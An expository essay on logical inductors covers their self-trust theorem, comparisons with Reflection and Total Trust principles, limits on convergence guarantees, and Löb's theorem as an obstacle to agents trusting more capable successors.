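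Ned Hall, David Lewis and Adam Elga defended a revised rule, often called New Reflection. It says that a person who supposes that the expert has certain probabilities should adopt the probabilities the expert would have after learning that it has them. This solves the problem in the example, because an expert that learned its own probability for a was 0.7 would also infer that the situation is a, and would raise that probability to 1.

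Dorst and colleagues object that this rule is too weak. Suppose a person thinks situations a and b are equally likely, and an anti-expert assigns a probability of 0.2 to a if the situation is a and 0.8 if it is b. She knows that the anti-expert will favour the wrong answer. Yet she satisfies New Reflection, because an anti-expert that learned its own probability for a would also correctly identify the situation. Her probability for a also equals the average of the anti-expert's possible probabilities, since 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.5. This resembles the inverted case, but with a modest expert and less extreme numbers.

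Dorst had earlier proposed a rule based on thresholds, called Simple Trust:

P(q | the expert's probability for q is at least t) ≥ t.

The table shows how the three rules classify a person who thinks a and b equally likely.

| Rule | Modest expert (0.7 or 0.4) | Anti-expert (0.2 or 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt the expert's exact probability | violated | violated |
| New Reflection | satisfied | satisfied |
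| Simple Trust | satisfied | violated |

Only Simple Trust distinguishes the modest expert from the anti-expert. If the modest expert's probability for a is at least 0.7, the situation is a, so the person's probability for a is 1, which satisfies Simple Trust. If the anti-expert's probability for a is at least 0.8, the situation is b, so the person's probability for a is 0, which violates it.

The self-trust theorem has the same threshold form, which suits modest experts. If a person supposes that the expert's probability for q is exactly 0.7, she may gain information that the expert lacks, and this could move her own probability up or down. If she supposes only that the expert's probability is at least 0.7, Dorst and colleagues argue that any such information plausibly counts in favour of q. If so, an expert who learned the same thing would still give q a probability of at least 0.7.

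The paradoxical sentences are an exception, since learning that the later price of φₙ is at least 0.5 refutes φₙ. The later inductor is an anti-expert about φₙ on a tiny scale. The anti-expert described by Dorst and colleagues assigns probability 0.2 to a when a is true and 0.8 when a is false. The later inductor's price for φₙ is likewise below 0.5 exactly when φₙ is true, but its prices are much closer together, such as 0.4999 and 0.5001. Simple Trust would rightly fail for both because it uses a sharp threshold. Trust with the soft threshold can hold for the inductor because it barely distinguishes prices so close together, but it would still fail for the anti-expert, whose two probabilities are far apart.

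A modest expert can be very unsure of its own probabilities, but by the introspection theorem, an inductor's uncertainty about its own current price eventually falls below any fixed margin. This lets it meet a stricter condition than Simple Trust. Suppose a weight is positive only when the later price of φₙ is between 0.69 and 0.71, and varies continuously with that price. If the expected weight does not tend to 0, the weighted theorem implies that today's probability for φₙ, given a later price in this window, is between about 0.69 and 0.71. Dorst and colleagues point out that Simple Trust does not imply this, even when combined with its counterpart for low probabilities. The weighted theorem is therefore close to the Reflection Principle, but uses a narrow window instead of an exact value.

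A person can trust a modest expert even when her own probability differs from the one she expects the expert to give. Suppose she thinks situations a and b are equally likely, and the expert's probability for a is 0.9 in situation a and 0.2 in situation b. The expert is closer to the truth than she is in both situations, so she should defer to it. But she expects its probability for a to be 0.55 on average, while hers is 0.5. A gap like this between a logical inductor's current price and the later price it expects has to disappear in the long run.

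### Trusting estimates of quantities

Someone can trust an expert's probabilities for sentences without trusting its estimates of quantities. Dorst and colleagues found a counterexample with three possible situations, where a quantity equals 29, −3 or −13.

| Situation | Value | Person's probability | Expert's probabilities for situations 1, 2, 3 | Expert's estimate of the quantity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
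| 1 | 29 | 0.17 | 0.45, 0.10, 0.45 | 6.9 |
| 2 | −3 | 0.56 | 0.15, 0.70, 0.15 | 0.3 |
| 3 | −13 | 0.27 | 0.30, 0.10, 0.60 | 0.6 |

The person in this example satisfies Simple Trust for every proposition, and also a stronger version for conditional probabilities. She is certain that the expert's estimate of the quantity is positive, because it is positive in all three situations, but her own estimate is −0.26.

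Dorst and colleagues therefore propose a stronger rule, Total Trust, which extends the threshold condition to every quantity. Given that the expert's estimate of a quantity is at least t, a person's own estimate should also be at least t. They prove that a person satisfies this rule exactly when she would always be willing to let the expert make her decisions.

Logical inductors satisfy a soft version of Total Trust in the limit. Let the weight in the weighted theorem be a soft threshold for "E_f(n)(Xₙ) > t". Whenever the weight is positive the later estimate is above t, so

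Eₙ("Xₙ × w_f(n)") ≳ₙ t × Eₙ("w_f(n)").

The quantity in the table lies outside the range from 0 to 1, but adding 13 and dividing by 42 brings it inside. If an inductor priced a whole list of such quantities as this person does, with its later self as the expert, a trader could buy them at the low estimate and sell them later at the higher one.

### Later selves that deserve no deference

It can be irrational to defer to one's later self, for example after taking a drug that makes people believe they can fly. This example goes back to *Clever bookies and coherent beliefs* (Christensen, 1991), which criticizes the Reflection Principle and the betting arguments for it. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 1% chance that she will be able to fly tomorrow, but knows that the drug will raise her estimate to 99%. A bookmaker who also knows this can pay her 1 cent today for a bet that pays $1 if she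 can fly, then sell it back to her tomorrow for 99 cents. He makes 98 cents whether or not she can fly. Yet she would be foolish to avoid the loss by becoming confident today that she can fly.

Examples like this cast doubt on betting arguments that involve prices at different times. *Diachronic Dutch Books* asks whether these examples should make us distrust all such arguments, including David Lewis's argument for updating by conditioning. The proof of self-trust also relies on a trader who opens a bet on one day and closes it on a later day, so it may seem open to the same doubt.

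The woman's loss comes from a fault in tomorrow's probabilities, while her probabilities today are fine. A logical inductor can't have such a fault in either its earlier or its later prices, because the logical induction criterion applies to the whole sequence. A reasoner that kept moving from sensible prices to foolish ones would lose money to a trader who noticed the pattern, so it would not be a logical inductor. The theorem applies only to reasoners whose later prices are not foolish in any way that a fast trader could exploit forever, so it doesn't cover reasoners who expect to become foolish.

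*Distorted Reflection* (Briggs 2009) restricts the Reflection Principle in a similar way. Under Briggs's Qualified Reflection, an agent should obey the principle only if she is certain that she will update by conditioning on true evidence. The drug violates this condition because it changes her beliefs by other means. Forgetting violates it too, because conditioning never removes information. Few people can be certain that they will always update by conditioning on true evidence, but Briggs shows that an agent who is nearly certain of it should come close to obeying the principle.

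The assumptions behind the self-trust theorem exclude the same cases in a different way. The theorem covers only prices that the program computes correctly, which excludes drugs, and it assumes that every sentence the deductive process lists is true, which excludes false evidence. Proved sentences stay on the list. An inductor also can't keep forgetting conclusions it reached without proof. If its prices for a sequence of sentences kept falling back from 0.95 to 0.50, a trader could exploit it by selling at the high price and buying back at the low one.

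Briggs's condition concerns what the agent is certain of, whereas the theorem requires only that traders cannot exploit the inductor's prices. The inductor does not update by conditioning, and it will trust its prices even if it does not believe that it is a logical inductor.

The theorem allows finitely many lapses. Suppose a programmer alters an inductor so that it publishes nonsense prices on day 200 and normal prices on every other day. It is still a logical inductor, because Garrabrant and colleagues prove that changing the prices on finitely many days does not affect whether a market meets the criterion. On day 100 this inductor may already be sure that its day 200 prices will be nonsense, and it need not defer to them. If it published nonsense on every hundredth day instead, a trader could wait for those days and profit on each one.

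## Checking whether a guarantee covers a given question

Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Someone using a logical inductor to assess it might ask whether to trust tomorrow's price more than today's. The self-trust theorem doesn't settle this, because it applies to a list of sentences rather than a single one, and it allows errors on finitely many days. Whether a guarantee applies depends on six features of the question.

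### One sentence or a sequence

Nearly all the guarantees concern sequences. Under provability induction, for every efficiently computable sequence of theorems φ₁, φ₂, … and every margin, there is a day N after which the price of φₙ on day n always lies within that margin of 1. The day N may differ from one sequence to another, and no logical inductor has a single N that works for all of them.

No inductor has a fixed day after which it prices φₙ above 0.99 on day n for every sequence of theorems and below 0.01 for every sequence of refutable sentences. Suppose day 5,000 were such a day. Any theorem is the 5,001st member of the sequence that repeats it every day, so the inductor would price every theorem above 0.99 on day 5,001. It would likewise price every refutable sentence below 0.01. A program could then separate the theorems from the refutable sentences by computing that day's prices,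 but no program can separate them. In the algorithm of Garrabrant and colleagues, the bound for theorems fails more directly, because only finitely many sentences have a price above 0 on any given day, which leaves infinitely many theorems at 0.

Let φ be Goldbach's conjecture. No theorem guarantees that the inductor will price the single sentence "P₁₀₀(φ) > 0.7" well on day 100. That depends on whether it has learned by then how the sentence relates to its own program. A guarantee does cover the sequence "P₁(φ) > 0.7", "P₂(φ) > 0.7", "P₃(φ) > 0.7", …, since φ may stay the same while the day varies. From some day on, the inductor prices each day's sentence near 1 if it is true and near 0 if it is false, except possibly when its price for φ is within the usual tolerance of 0.7.

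The guarantees match the nth sentence with day n, but this matters less. If φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, … is an efficiently computable list of theorems, then so are its even-numbered and odd-numbered members. The inductor therefore learns to believe two new theorems a day, φ₂ₙ and φ₂ₙ₊₁ by day n, and the same argument works for φ with index n² or 10n³ + 3. Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that this knowledge persists, so for large n the price of φₙ is close to 1 on day n and on every later day.

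### Whether a fast program can write the questions down

The questions must be quick to write, even if answering them takes a long time. For example, "The 2ⁿth decimal digit of π is even" meets this requirement because writing it takes only a fixed formula and the number n.

The paradoxical sentences give a list of theorems that the guarantee doesn't cover. Let χₙ be true exactly when its price on day n is below 0.8, and let τₙ be whichever of χₙ and its negation is true. Every τₙ is a theorem, so if a polynomial-time program could write the list, the price of τₙ on day n would tend to 1. But the price of χₙ tends to 0.8 and that of its negation to 0.2, so the price of τₙ is always near one of those two values for large n. No polynomial-time program can therefore write the list, which requires determining whether the price of each χₙ is below 0.8. This also means that no logical inductor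 can run in polynomial time, because a program that computed its prices that quickly could also write every τₙ.

Describing a sentence is sometimes possible when picking it out is not. Let φₙ be "the 2ⁿth decimal digit of π is even", and suppose that no fast program can predict these digits. By day 2ⁿ there is time to compute the digit, and the inductor will by then favour the right answer for all large n. A list of the answers it will favour is not efficiently computable, and each of them costs about 50 cents on day n. But a fast program can write

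"φₙ is true if and only if its price on day 2ⁿ is above 0.5."

The statement that the inductor's later answer will be right is a theorem for all large n, so its price on day n tends to 1. The inductor can be sure of this statement while having no idea what the answer will be.

Polynomial time is partly a convenient choice. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that a stricter limit, such as n² steps, would give a "dumber" inductor with a better running time. The guarantees would also cover fewer questions.

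### Which later day the question is about

In a question about a later price, the day must be given by a deferral function, which a program can compute in time polynomial in that day's number. The table applies this requirement to rules one might want to use for a sequence φₙ.

| Rule for the later day | Deferral function? |
|---|---|
| Day 2ⁿ | Yes |
| Day n + s, where s is the number of steps a proof search takes to settle φₙ | Yes, if the axioms settle every φₙ |
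| The day on which the deductive process first settles φₙ | Not in general |
| The first day after n on which φₙ costs more than 0.9 | Not in general |
| The first day after n from which the price of φₙ stays within 0.01 of its limit | Not in general |

Asking whether the inductor will be right about φₙ once there is a proof requires a rule for choosing a day by which φₙ has been settled. Suppose the deductive process on day m lists the theorems with proofs of at most m characters. The obvious way to check whether it has settled φₙ is to go through every text of that length, which takes exponential time in m. Choosing a later day avoids this problem. One can search for a proof or refutation of φₙ and use the number of steps the search takes as the day, since computing that number takes about as many steps as the number itself. If the axioms leave φₙ undecided, however, the search never ends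 and the rule gives no day. A trader in one of the proofs by Garrabrant and colleagues uses a similar method, treating a bet as open until a slow check has had time to finish.

The self-trust theorem covers whether the inductor trusts its price on a day chosen in advance, supposing that this price is high. It does not cover whether the inductor trusts its price on the first day it becomes confident. That day may never come, and even if it does, finding it generally means running the inductor, which takes longer than polynomial time.

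The last rule in the table fails more badly, because no program can find the day for every sentence. If one could, another program could look up the sentence's price after that day, which would be at least 0.99 for a theorem and at most 0.01 for a refutable sentence. That program would again separate theorems from refutable sentences.

### Whether enough time has passed

Changing a logical inductor's prices on finitely many days leaves it a logical inductor, a property Garrabrant and colleagues call closure under finite perturbations. For example, it would still be a logical inductor if every price in its first million days were replaced with 0. Any one trader can gain only a limited amount in a million days, and exploitation requires gains without limit.

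On day 1,000,000 the altered market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 0. It also prices at 0 the true sentence that this price is below 0.5. One could alter the prices on the first trillion days, or on any other finite number of days, and the market would still be a logical inductor. A guarantee that holds for all logical inductors therefore cannot apply to a stated date. It can cover whether the inductor's errors about its own prices on this list eventually stay below 0.01, but not whether they are below 0.01 on day 1,000,000.

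One might hope to do better for a particular inductor. In the algorithm of Garrabrant and colleagues, trader number k with a budget of b dollars has a weight of 2 to the power −(k + b) in the merged trader. The merged trader can gain at most $1, and the weighted losses of all the other traders are at most $2. Any one trader's weighted gain is therefore at most $3, so its unweighted gain is at most 3 × 2ᵏ⁺ᵇ dollars.

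If the trader that buys theorems priced below 95 cents and never risks more than a dollar is number 100 on the list, it can gain up to 3 × 2¹⁰¹ dollars, or about 7.6 × 10³⁰. At a profit of 5 cents a share, it could buy about 1.5 × 10³² underpriced shares before reaching that bound. The bound doesn't limit when it buys them, because the trader waits for proofs before it buys more. Trader number k also doesn't start trading until day k, so a trader far down the list has no influence for a long time. A trader's position depends on an arbitrary choice of list. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm's running time underspecified because it depends heavily on the order in which the program lists traders and candidate prices.

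Even a much better algorithm could not come with a computable timetable. Suppose a program could take any sentence φ and any margin ε, and name a day after which the price of φ would stay above 1 − ε if φ is a theorem. To find out whether φ is a theorem, one could then run two searches side by side:

- a proof search, which looks for a proof of φ;
- a price search, which looks for a margin ε and a day after the named one on which φ costs 1 − ε or less.

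If φ is a theorem, the proof search succeeds and the price search cannot. If φ is not a theorem, its limit belief is below 1, so the price search succeeds for some small enough margin. One search therefore always ends with the right answer. A program that could compute the days would thus let us decide which sentences are theorems of Peano arithmetic, which is impossible, so no such program exists.

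This also rules out a general bound on how long prices take to converge for sequences, because a sequence may repeat one sentence every day. It may still be possible to prove a bound for a particular sequence. Garrabrant and colleagues expect a trade-off between the time an inductor spends on each day's prices and the number of days the prices need to converge, but they do not quantify it. They suggest testing a practical version in a limited domain, using constant-time and linear-time traders and finding approximately stable prices by gradient descent, a standard method that improves a solution step by step.

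### A finite computation or all of them

The sentence "Peano arithmetic is consistent" is about proofs of every length. An inductor can become nearly certain of each finite part of this claim without becoming nearly certain of the whole.

Let f be any computable function, and consider the sentence

"no proof of a contradiction from Peano arithmetic has f(n) or fewer symbols".

Let f be a computable function, and consider for each day n the sentence "Peano arithmetic has no proof of a contradiction with at most f(n) symbols." If Peano arithmetic is consistent, the price of this sentence on day n tends to 1 as n grows. This holds even if f grows as fast as the Ackermann function, which outgrows every tower of exponentials of fixed height. Each sentence is a theorem, because Peano arithmetic can verify it by checking finitely many texts. Each is also quick to write, because it can contain the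 program for f in place of the value f(n). Provability induction therefore applies, and the inductor learns to trust the axioms for any proof length that a program can specify.

The same holds for theories stronger than the one the inductor works with. If ZFC, the usual axioms of set theory, is consistent, an inductor over Peano arithmetic learns to expect that ZFC yields no contradiction within f(n) symbols. Peano arithmetic cannot prove that ZFC is consistent, but it can check any finite collection of ZFC proofs.

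Garrabrant and colleagues concede that these two results are unimpressive by themselves. A program that assumed every theory was consistent until it found a contradiction would satisfy them, and would go on treating many inconsistent theories as consistent for a very long time. They therefore also prove that if a fast program can write down a sequence of inconsistent theories, the price of "the nth theory is consistent" on day n tends to 0. For example, the nth theory could be Peano arithmetic plus the axiom "prg outputs 3 on input n", where prg is a slow program that only ever outputs 0, 1 or 2. Deriving the contradiction may require running prg to the end, but the inductor learns to reject these theories long before that.

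However, if Peano arithmetic is consistent, it cannot prove the unrestricted claim that it is consistent, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Assuming it proves only truths, it cannot disprove the claim either. The claim is therefore undecided, and the inductor's limit belief in it lies strictly between 0 and 1.

A trader keeps the price of "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent" from tending to 0. If the price did tend to 0, the trader would buy one share when it fell below 50 cents, another below 25 cents, another below 12.5 cents, and so on, never spending more than $1 in total. Since the axioms never refute the sentence, there is always an assignment of truth values, consistent with everything listed so far, in which each share is worth $1. The trader's possible winnings would therefore grow without bound, and it would exploit the market. A trader that buys shares of "Peano arithmetic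 is consistent" in the same way keeps that price from tending to 0.

Garrabrant and colleagues call this property non-dogmatism. They also show that the limit belief in an undecided sentence φ differs from both 0 and 1 by at least C × 2⁻ᵏ, where C is a positive constant and k is roughly the length of the shortest program that prints φ. This guaranteed minimum is larger for simple sentences than for complicated ones.

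Suppose the limit belief in the consistency of Peano arithmetic is 0.9. For any computable f and large n, the inductor is almost certain that there is no contradiction within f(n) symbols, but it gives a probability of about 0.1 to there being a longer one. Logicians would explain the remaining 0.1 by non-standard numbers. The axioms of Peano arithmetic also hold in structures that contain extra, infinitely large "numbers", so no theorem rules these structures out. In some of them, such a number encodes a "proof" of a contradiction. Keeping the probability of a contradiction above zero is useful because one can condition a logical inductor on any sentence that the axioms do not refute, and the result is a logical inductor for the enlarged theory.

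The same distinction applies to questions about the inductor's own prices. Consider a program that runs the inductor and stops if the price of φ ever exceeds 0.9. Suppose it never stops, but Peano arithmetic cannot prove this. The inductor's price for "the program stops within f(n) steps" then tends to 0 for every computable f, but its price for "the program stops at some point" tends to a value above 0.

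### A later day or the limit itself

The self-trust guarantee does not cover limit beliefs. A deferral function maps each day to a specific later day, but a limit belief is the value that prices converge to over all days, so the trader in the proof would have no day on which to close its bets.

A question about the limit of the price of φ may also be hard to state, because a logically uncertain variable must be a quantity that the theory proves to have exactly one value. The usual proof that prices converge assumes that the deductive process never lists a contradiction. Peano arithmetic cannot prove this about its own theorems, so it may be unable to prove that the limit exists.

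Garrabrant (2016), in *Logical Inductors that trust their limits*, asked whether some logical inductor over Peano arithmetic avoids both problems. For every sentence φ, Peano arithmetic should prove that the limit belief P∞(φ) exists and lies between 0 and 1, and the inductor should satisfy

Eₙ("P∞(φ)") ≈ₙ Pₙ(φ).

We can easily meet the first requirement by making the usual algorithm set all prices to 0 forever if the list of theorems turns out to be inconsistent. This never happens, because Peano arithmetic is consistent, but the change allows Peano arithmetic to prove that the limits exist. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, the limits exist by the usual proof, and if it is inconsistent, they are 0.

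However, this inductor violates the formula. Its price for a trivial truth such as "1 + 1 = 2" tends to 1. Peano arithmetic proves that the limit of this price is 1 if Peano arithmetic is consistent and 0 otherwise, so the inductor's expectation of the limit tends to the probability it assigns, in the limit, to Peano arithmetic being consistent. If that probability is 0.9, the inductor becomes practically certain that 1 + 1 = 2, but the average confidence it expects to end up with is only about 90%.

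A reply to Garrabrant proposed changing the deductive process instead. If the modified process finds that its list would become inconsistent, it stops adding theorems and instead adds, each day, the alphabetically first sentence that is propositionally consistent with the list. Peano arithmetic can then prove, without assuming its own consistency, that the prices converge. To show that the inductor trusts its limits, the reply also claimed that for each sentence φ and each margin, there is a finite set of days such that Peano arithmetic proves that the price of φ is within that margin of its limit on all other days. Its author later marked this step as false and added that the failure suggests the construction is broken.

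The theorem on convergence rates shows why the step cannot work for every sentence. If such proofs always existed, a program could search for one and use it to find a day after which the price of φ stays close to its limit. No program can do this for every theorem. Peano arithmetic proves that such a day exists, but it need not prove that any particular day qualifies.

The reply's author also argued that doubts about consistency don't distort the inductor's expectations for days that a program can compute. Suppose the inductor prices φ at 0.6 and "Peano arithmetic is consistent" at 0.9. For large n, it expects φ's price on day 2n to be about 0.6, even if it supposes that Peano arithmetic is consistent. This agrees with the theorem on weighted later estimates. The price of the consistency sentence has nearly settled by then, so it will be about 0.9 on day 2n whether φ's price that day is low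 or high.

### A market that starts at the limit

The limit beliefs of a logical inductor obey the laws of probability exactly and give every theorem probability 1. A market that used these beliefs as its prices every day from the start would still not be a logical inductor, because a logical inductor must be computable and no program can compute these prices. Even without the computability requirement, a trader could exploit them.

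Suppose the language contains symbols b₁, b₂, b₃, … for statements that the axioms do not mention, so the axioms refute no consistent combination of them. Either b₁ or "not b₁" costs at most 50 cents, and the trader buys a share of the cheaper one. Adding b₂ or "not b₂" to this choice gives two combinations, one of which costs at most 25 cents. The trader buys a share of that combination and continues in the same way, spending at most 50 + 25 + 12.5 + … cents, or $1 in total. The axioms never rule out that all its choices are true, so its possible winnings have no upper bound.

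Traders may not use the rule of buying the cheaper side, because it switches abruptly at a threshold price. If prices never moved, a trader could revise its holdings at no cost, so it could get as close as it liked to the rule's holdings by switching gradually over narrower and narrower price ranges. This fails against a real logical inductor, because prices can move against the trader.

The result seems to conflict with the idea that a reasoner's changes of mind should lead towards an ideal state of knowledge. Demski finds it puzzling but not a serious objection, since a logical inductor still comes to trust its later beliefs more than its present ones. He has also described unpublished work on a weaker criterion that a constant market can meet. Sam Eisenstat found most of the proof.

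As Demski recalls the theorem, if a general rule sets prices in response to whatever a deductive process has listed so far, and it meets the weaker criterion for every deductive process, then it also meets the original criterion. Only markets made for one particular process can therefore benefit from the weaker criterion. For example, a market could start at the limit beliefs for Peano arithmetic, so that its prices already reflect everything the process will ever prove. Demski regards this as foreknowledge rather than induction, and he thinks the original paper should have required success with every deductive process. He stated the theorem from memory, allowed that it might need further technical assumptions, and had not written it up when a reader later asked.

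## Approving a more capable successor's conclusions

A reasoner needs some reason to accept a successor's conclusions before handing over its open questions. The successor may run for longer, use different code or start from different axioms. The self-trust theorem gives a logical inductor such a reason if the successor is the same program on a later day. The theorem's proof fails for most other successors, and a good track record can only partly replace it.

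Fallenstein and Soares, in *Vingean Reflection*, study how an agent can reason reliably about future versions of itself that are far more intelligent than it is. The name refers to the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. An agent that could predict its successor's actions in detail would already be as smart as the successor, so it has to reason about the successor in abstract terms. Fallenstein and Soares call this the Vingean principle in their abstract, which MIRI's *New report* (2015) reproduces. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.)

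The article *Vingean reflection* gives the example of Deep Blue, the chess computer that played Garry Kasparov. Its programmers could not foresee its moves. They decided to run it because their understanding of how it searched through possible games justified the belief that it would try to win and would do so effectively.

Bayesian decision theory, the usual theory of rational choice, cannot describe this kind of belief. As *Embedded Agency* (2019) explains, the theory assumes that an agent knows all logical facts, so an agent that knows its future self will act rationally can also work out exactly what that self will do.

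### Trusting whatever one can prove

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied the problem in 2013 for agents that act only on proofs. Suppose an agent uses a theory T, such as Peano arithmetic, and is considering a successor that also uses T. The agent cannot go through the successor's future proofs one by one, so it needs the general principle that if T proves any sentence φ, then φ is true. If □φ means "T proves φ", the agent needs T to prove □φ → φ for every φ.

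Löb's theorem, which Martin Löb published in 1955, implies that no consistent T can prove □φ → φ for every φ. This limit is called the Löbian obstacle. By the theorem, if T proves □φ → φ, then T already proves φ. A theory that proved □φ → φ for every φ would prove it for "0 = 1", so it would prove 0 = 1 and therefore every other statement.

The proof uses three facts about provability:

- necessitation: if T proves A, then T proves □A;
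- distribution: T proves that if □(A → B) and □A, then □B;
- introspection: T proves that if □A, then □□A.

Assume that T proves □φ → φ. The diagonal lemma supplies a sentence L for which T proves

L is true if and only if (□L → φ).

1. Suppose □L. Since T proves that L implies □L → φ, necessitation and distribution give □(□L → φ).
2. By introspection, □L also gives □□L.
3. Distribution combines these two results into □φ. So T proves □L → □φ.
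4. By the assumption, □φ implies φ. So T proves □L → φ.
5. This last statement is equivalent to L, so T proves L.
6. By necessitation T proves □L, and by step 4 it proves φ.

The proof is not specific to arithmetic, and many theories of knowledge and belief make the same three assumptions. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics, including S4, S5 and KD45, become inconsistent once their language has self-referential sentences. In S4 and S5 whatever an agent knows is true, and in KD45 no agent believes a contradiction. Either assumption implies □φ → φ for φ = "0 = 1", and Löb's theorem then yields a proof of "0 = 1". The paper offers two weaker logics that avoid this inconsistency.

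An agent can still approve a successor that uses weaker axioms. For example, an agent that uses Peano arithmetic plus the axiom scheme "whatever Peano arithmetic proves is true" can trust a successor that uses Peano arithmetic alone. That successor would need its own successor to use a still weaker theory. An agent that starts with five such schemes, each stating that whatever the previous theory proves is true, can approve five generations of successors, each with one fewer scheme than the last.

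An agent can also inspect each proof when it arrives. In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin proposes that programs able to modify themselves should accept only modifications that carry proofs. A fixed checker that reads every proof does not need to believe in advance that all future proofs lead to true conclusions. It meets the Löbian obstacle only if it lets a successor act on proofs it has not seen, or replaces itself with a new checker. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) draws a related distinction between a second agent that only thinks and one that may also act. If the second agent only thinks, the first can handle its judgements with methods for trusting particular conclusions. Before letting the second agent act, the first must affirm every judgement it might make.

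### The same argument with prices

Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, *Understanding Trust*, 2025). We can see why by replacing "T proves φ" with "the price of φ on day n is above 0.9".

Suppose a logical inductor prices "0 = 1" at 0.001 on day 100. The theory can retrace this computation, so it proves that the price is not above 0.9. A conditional with a false "if" part is true, so the theory also proves

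"if the price of '0 = 1' on day 100 is above 0.9, then 0 = 1".

If Löb's theorem applied to prices, the theory would have to prove 0 = 1. The theory does not prove this, so Löb's theorem does not apply to prices. The corresponding statement about proofs would have to cover infinitely many texts, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent theory cannot prove that statement.

The three facts about provability fare differently when prices take the place of proofs.

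| Fact | With "price above 0.9" |
|---|---|
| Necessitation | Holds for any given theorem from some day on |
| Distribution | Fails: prices of 0.95 for A and for A → B guarantee only about 0.90 for B |
| Introspection | Fails for prices very close to 0.9 |

The argument still works when distribution fails, because we can start from a higher threshold. Suppose the theory proves "if the price of φ is above 0.9, then φ", and let L be equivalent to "if the price of L is above 0.95, then φ". If L has a price of 0.96 on a late enough day, the inductor gives a price of, say, 0.99 to the statement that L's price is above 0.95. The price of φ must then be at least about 0.96 + 0.99 − 1, or 0.95. This is above 0.9, so φ is true.

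The argument shows that φ is true if L has a price of 0.96 or more. To finish the proof as Löb did, we would need the same conclusion for every price above 0.95. But if the price is 0.9501, the inductor may not recognise that it is above 0.95, and then we can conclude nothing about the price of φ. We can shrink the gap from 0.01 to any smaller positive margin by waiting for a later day, but not to zero.

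When φ is "0 = 1", the price of L ends up in this gap. L is then true exactly when its own price is at most 0.95, so it is one of the paradoxical sentences, and its price tends to 0.95. If L's price is 0.9501, the sentence "the price of L is above 0.95" is true, but its price is only about 0.05 because it is the negation of L.

Löb's theorem is an obstacle again if we ask for certainty about prices on unspecified days. The price of every theorem eventually exceeds 0.9. Suppose T could prove this, and could also prove that φ is true if its price exceeds 0.9 on any day. Then T would prove that if T proves φ, φ is true, and by Löb's theorem it would prove φ. An inductor's theory therefore cannot prove that every sentence the inductor ever prices above 0.9 is true. That claim would be wrong anyway, since about a tenth of the sentences priced at 0.9 should turn out false.

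*Probabilistic Payor Lemma?* describes a drawback of losing Löb's theorem. Suppose two programs each cooperate if they can prove that the other will. A proof that both cooperate would make both cooperate, so Löb's theorem implies that they do. This reasoning doesn't settle the outcome when the programs use prices instead of proofs. If each program cooperates when it prices the other's cooperation above 0.5, then mutual cooperation and mutual refusal are both self-fulfilling, just as the sentence "my price is above 0.5" has two accurate prices. The post considers whether a different lemma, which does not rely on Löb's theorem, could restore cooperation for probabilistic reasoners.

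*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) discusses an alternative to proofs and prices called heuristic estimators, procedures that revise an estimate of a quantity X in response to informal arguments. Such an estimator would trust itself if it raised its estimate on learning that there is a convincing argument that X is large, before seeing the argument. Löb's theorem does not seem to prevent this, but the paper adds that one cannot really investigate such a rule without a clearer picture of how these estimators would work.

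### A later self as a better reasoner

The self-trust theorem shows that a logical inductor gives φₙ a probability of at least about 0.9 on the supposition that its later price for φₙ is above 0.9. It can do this without predicting the later price, as it does for distant digits of π, and it never has to believe that all its later conclusions are true. The Vingean principle requires this kind of trust.

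In 2013, *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* presented the scheme by which a reasoner is certain of its own probabilities to any finite precision. It noted that resolving the Löbian obstacle would also require a computable version of the theory and a demonstration of how a self-modifying agent would use it. Logical induction provided a computable reasoner, though one that satisfies a different reflection principle. In 2016, researchers at MIRI saw the self-trust theorem as a feasible form of the principle they had sought, and hoped to apply it to problems in decision theory.

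The later self has a longer list of proved sentences and more computing time. *Logical Inductors contain Logical Inductors over other complexity classes* makes the advantage in computing time precise. A logical inductor's prices on days 2^(2ⁿ) (4, 16, 256, 65,536 and so on) themselves form a logical inductor that even exponential-time traders cannot exploit, relative to the list of proved sentences on the same days. Such a trader may use up to c × 2^(nᶜ) steps to choose its nth order, for some constant c.

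The proof turns the exponential-time trader into a polynomial-time one. Suppose a trader that uses 2^(n²) steps for its nth order exploits the selected prices. Its fifth order takes 2²⁵ steps, or about 34 million, and falls on day 4.3 billion. Its tenth takes 2¹⁰⁰ steps and falls on day 2¹⁰²⁴. A trader in the original market can therefore make the same trades by acting only on the selected days. Its running time is polynomial in the day number, so it would exploit the original inductor, which is impossible.

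The later prices can cover lists that the day-n guarantees leave out. Let Fₙ be a logical formula with n true-or-false variables, and call whichever of "Fₙ has a solution" and "Fₙ has no solution" is true the nth correct answer. Trying all 2ⁿ combinations finds it, but there may be no polynomial-time method. If there is none, provability induction does not apply to the day-n prices of these answers. An exponential-time program can still write the list, so provability induction applies to the later prices, and the price of the nth correct answer on day 2^(2ⁿ) tends to 1.

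The rule that sends n to 2^(2ⁿ) is also a deferral function, so the self-trust theorem applies to day 2^(2ⁿ). On day n, the inductor trusts a later version of itself that much stronger traders cannot exploit. The converse of the result on complexity classes fails. A market can have excellent prices on days 2^(2ⁿ) and worthless prices on all other days, so its full sequence of prices need not converge.

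### New code

In the proof of self-trust, the trader can close its bet on day f(n) because the later estimate is by then the market's current price. If the successor is a different system, the market's price for φₙ on day f(n) may differ from the successor's.

An inductor can trust a rewritten version of itself that produces the same prices. Suppose a programmer rewrites the inductor to run a thousand times faster. For each n, the theory can prove that the two programs give φₙ the same price on day f(n), by retracing both computations. These statements can be generated quickly, so by provability induction the inductor comes to believe each of them by day n. Its trust in its own later prices then extends to the new program's prices. It doesn't need a proof that the two programs always agree, which might not exist.

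### Another inductor with the same axioms

If the successor is a different logical inductor over the same deductive process, trust can fail completely on a sentence that the axioms leave undecided. Suppose the first inductor's probability for such a sentence φ settles at 0.3 and the successor's settles at 0.95. The first inductor can come to assign a probability near 1 to the successor's value being above 0.9, because this is a fact about a computation. Conditioning on that fact therefore leaves the first inductor's probability for φ at about 0.3.

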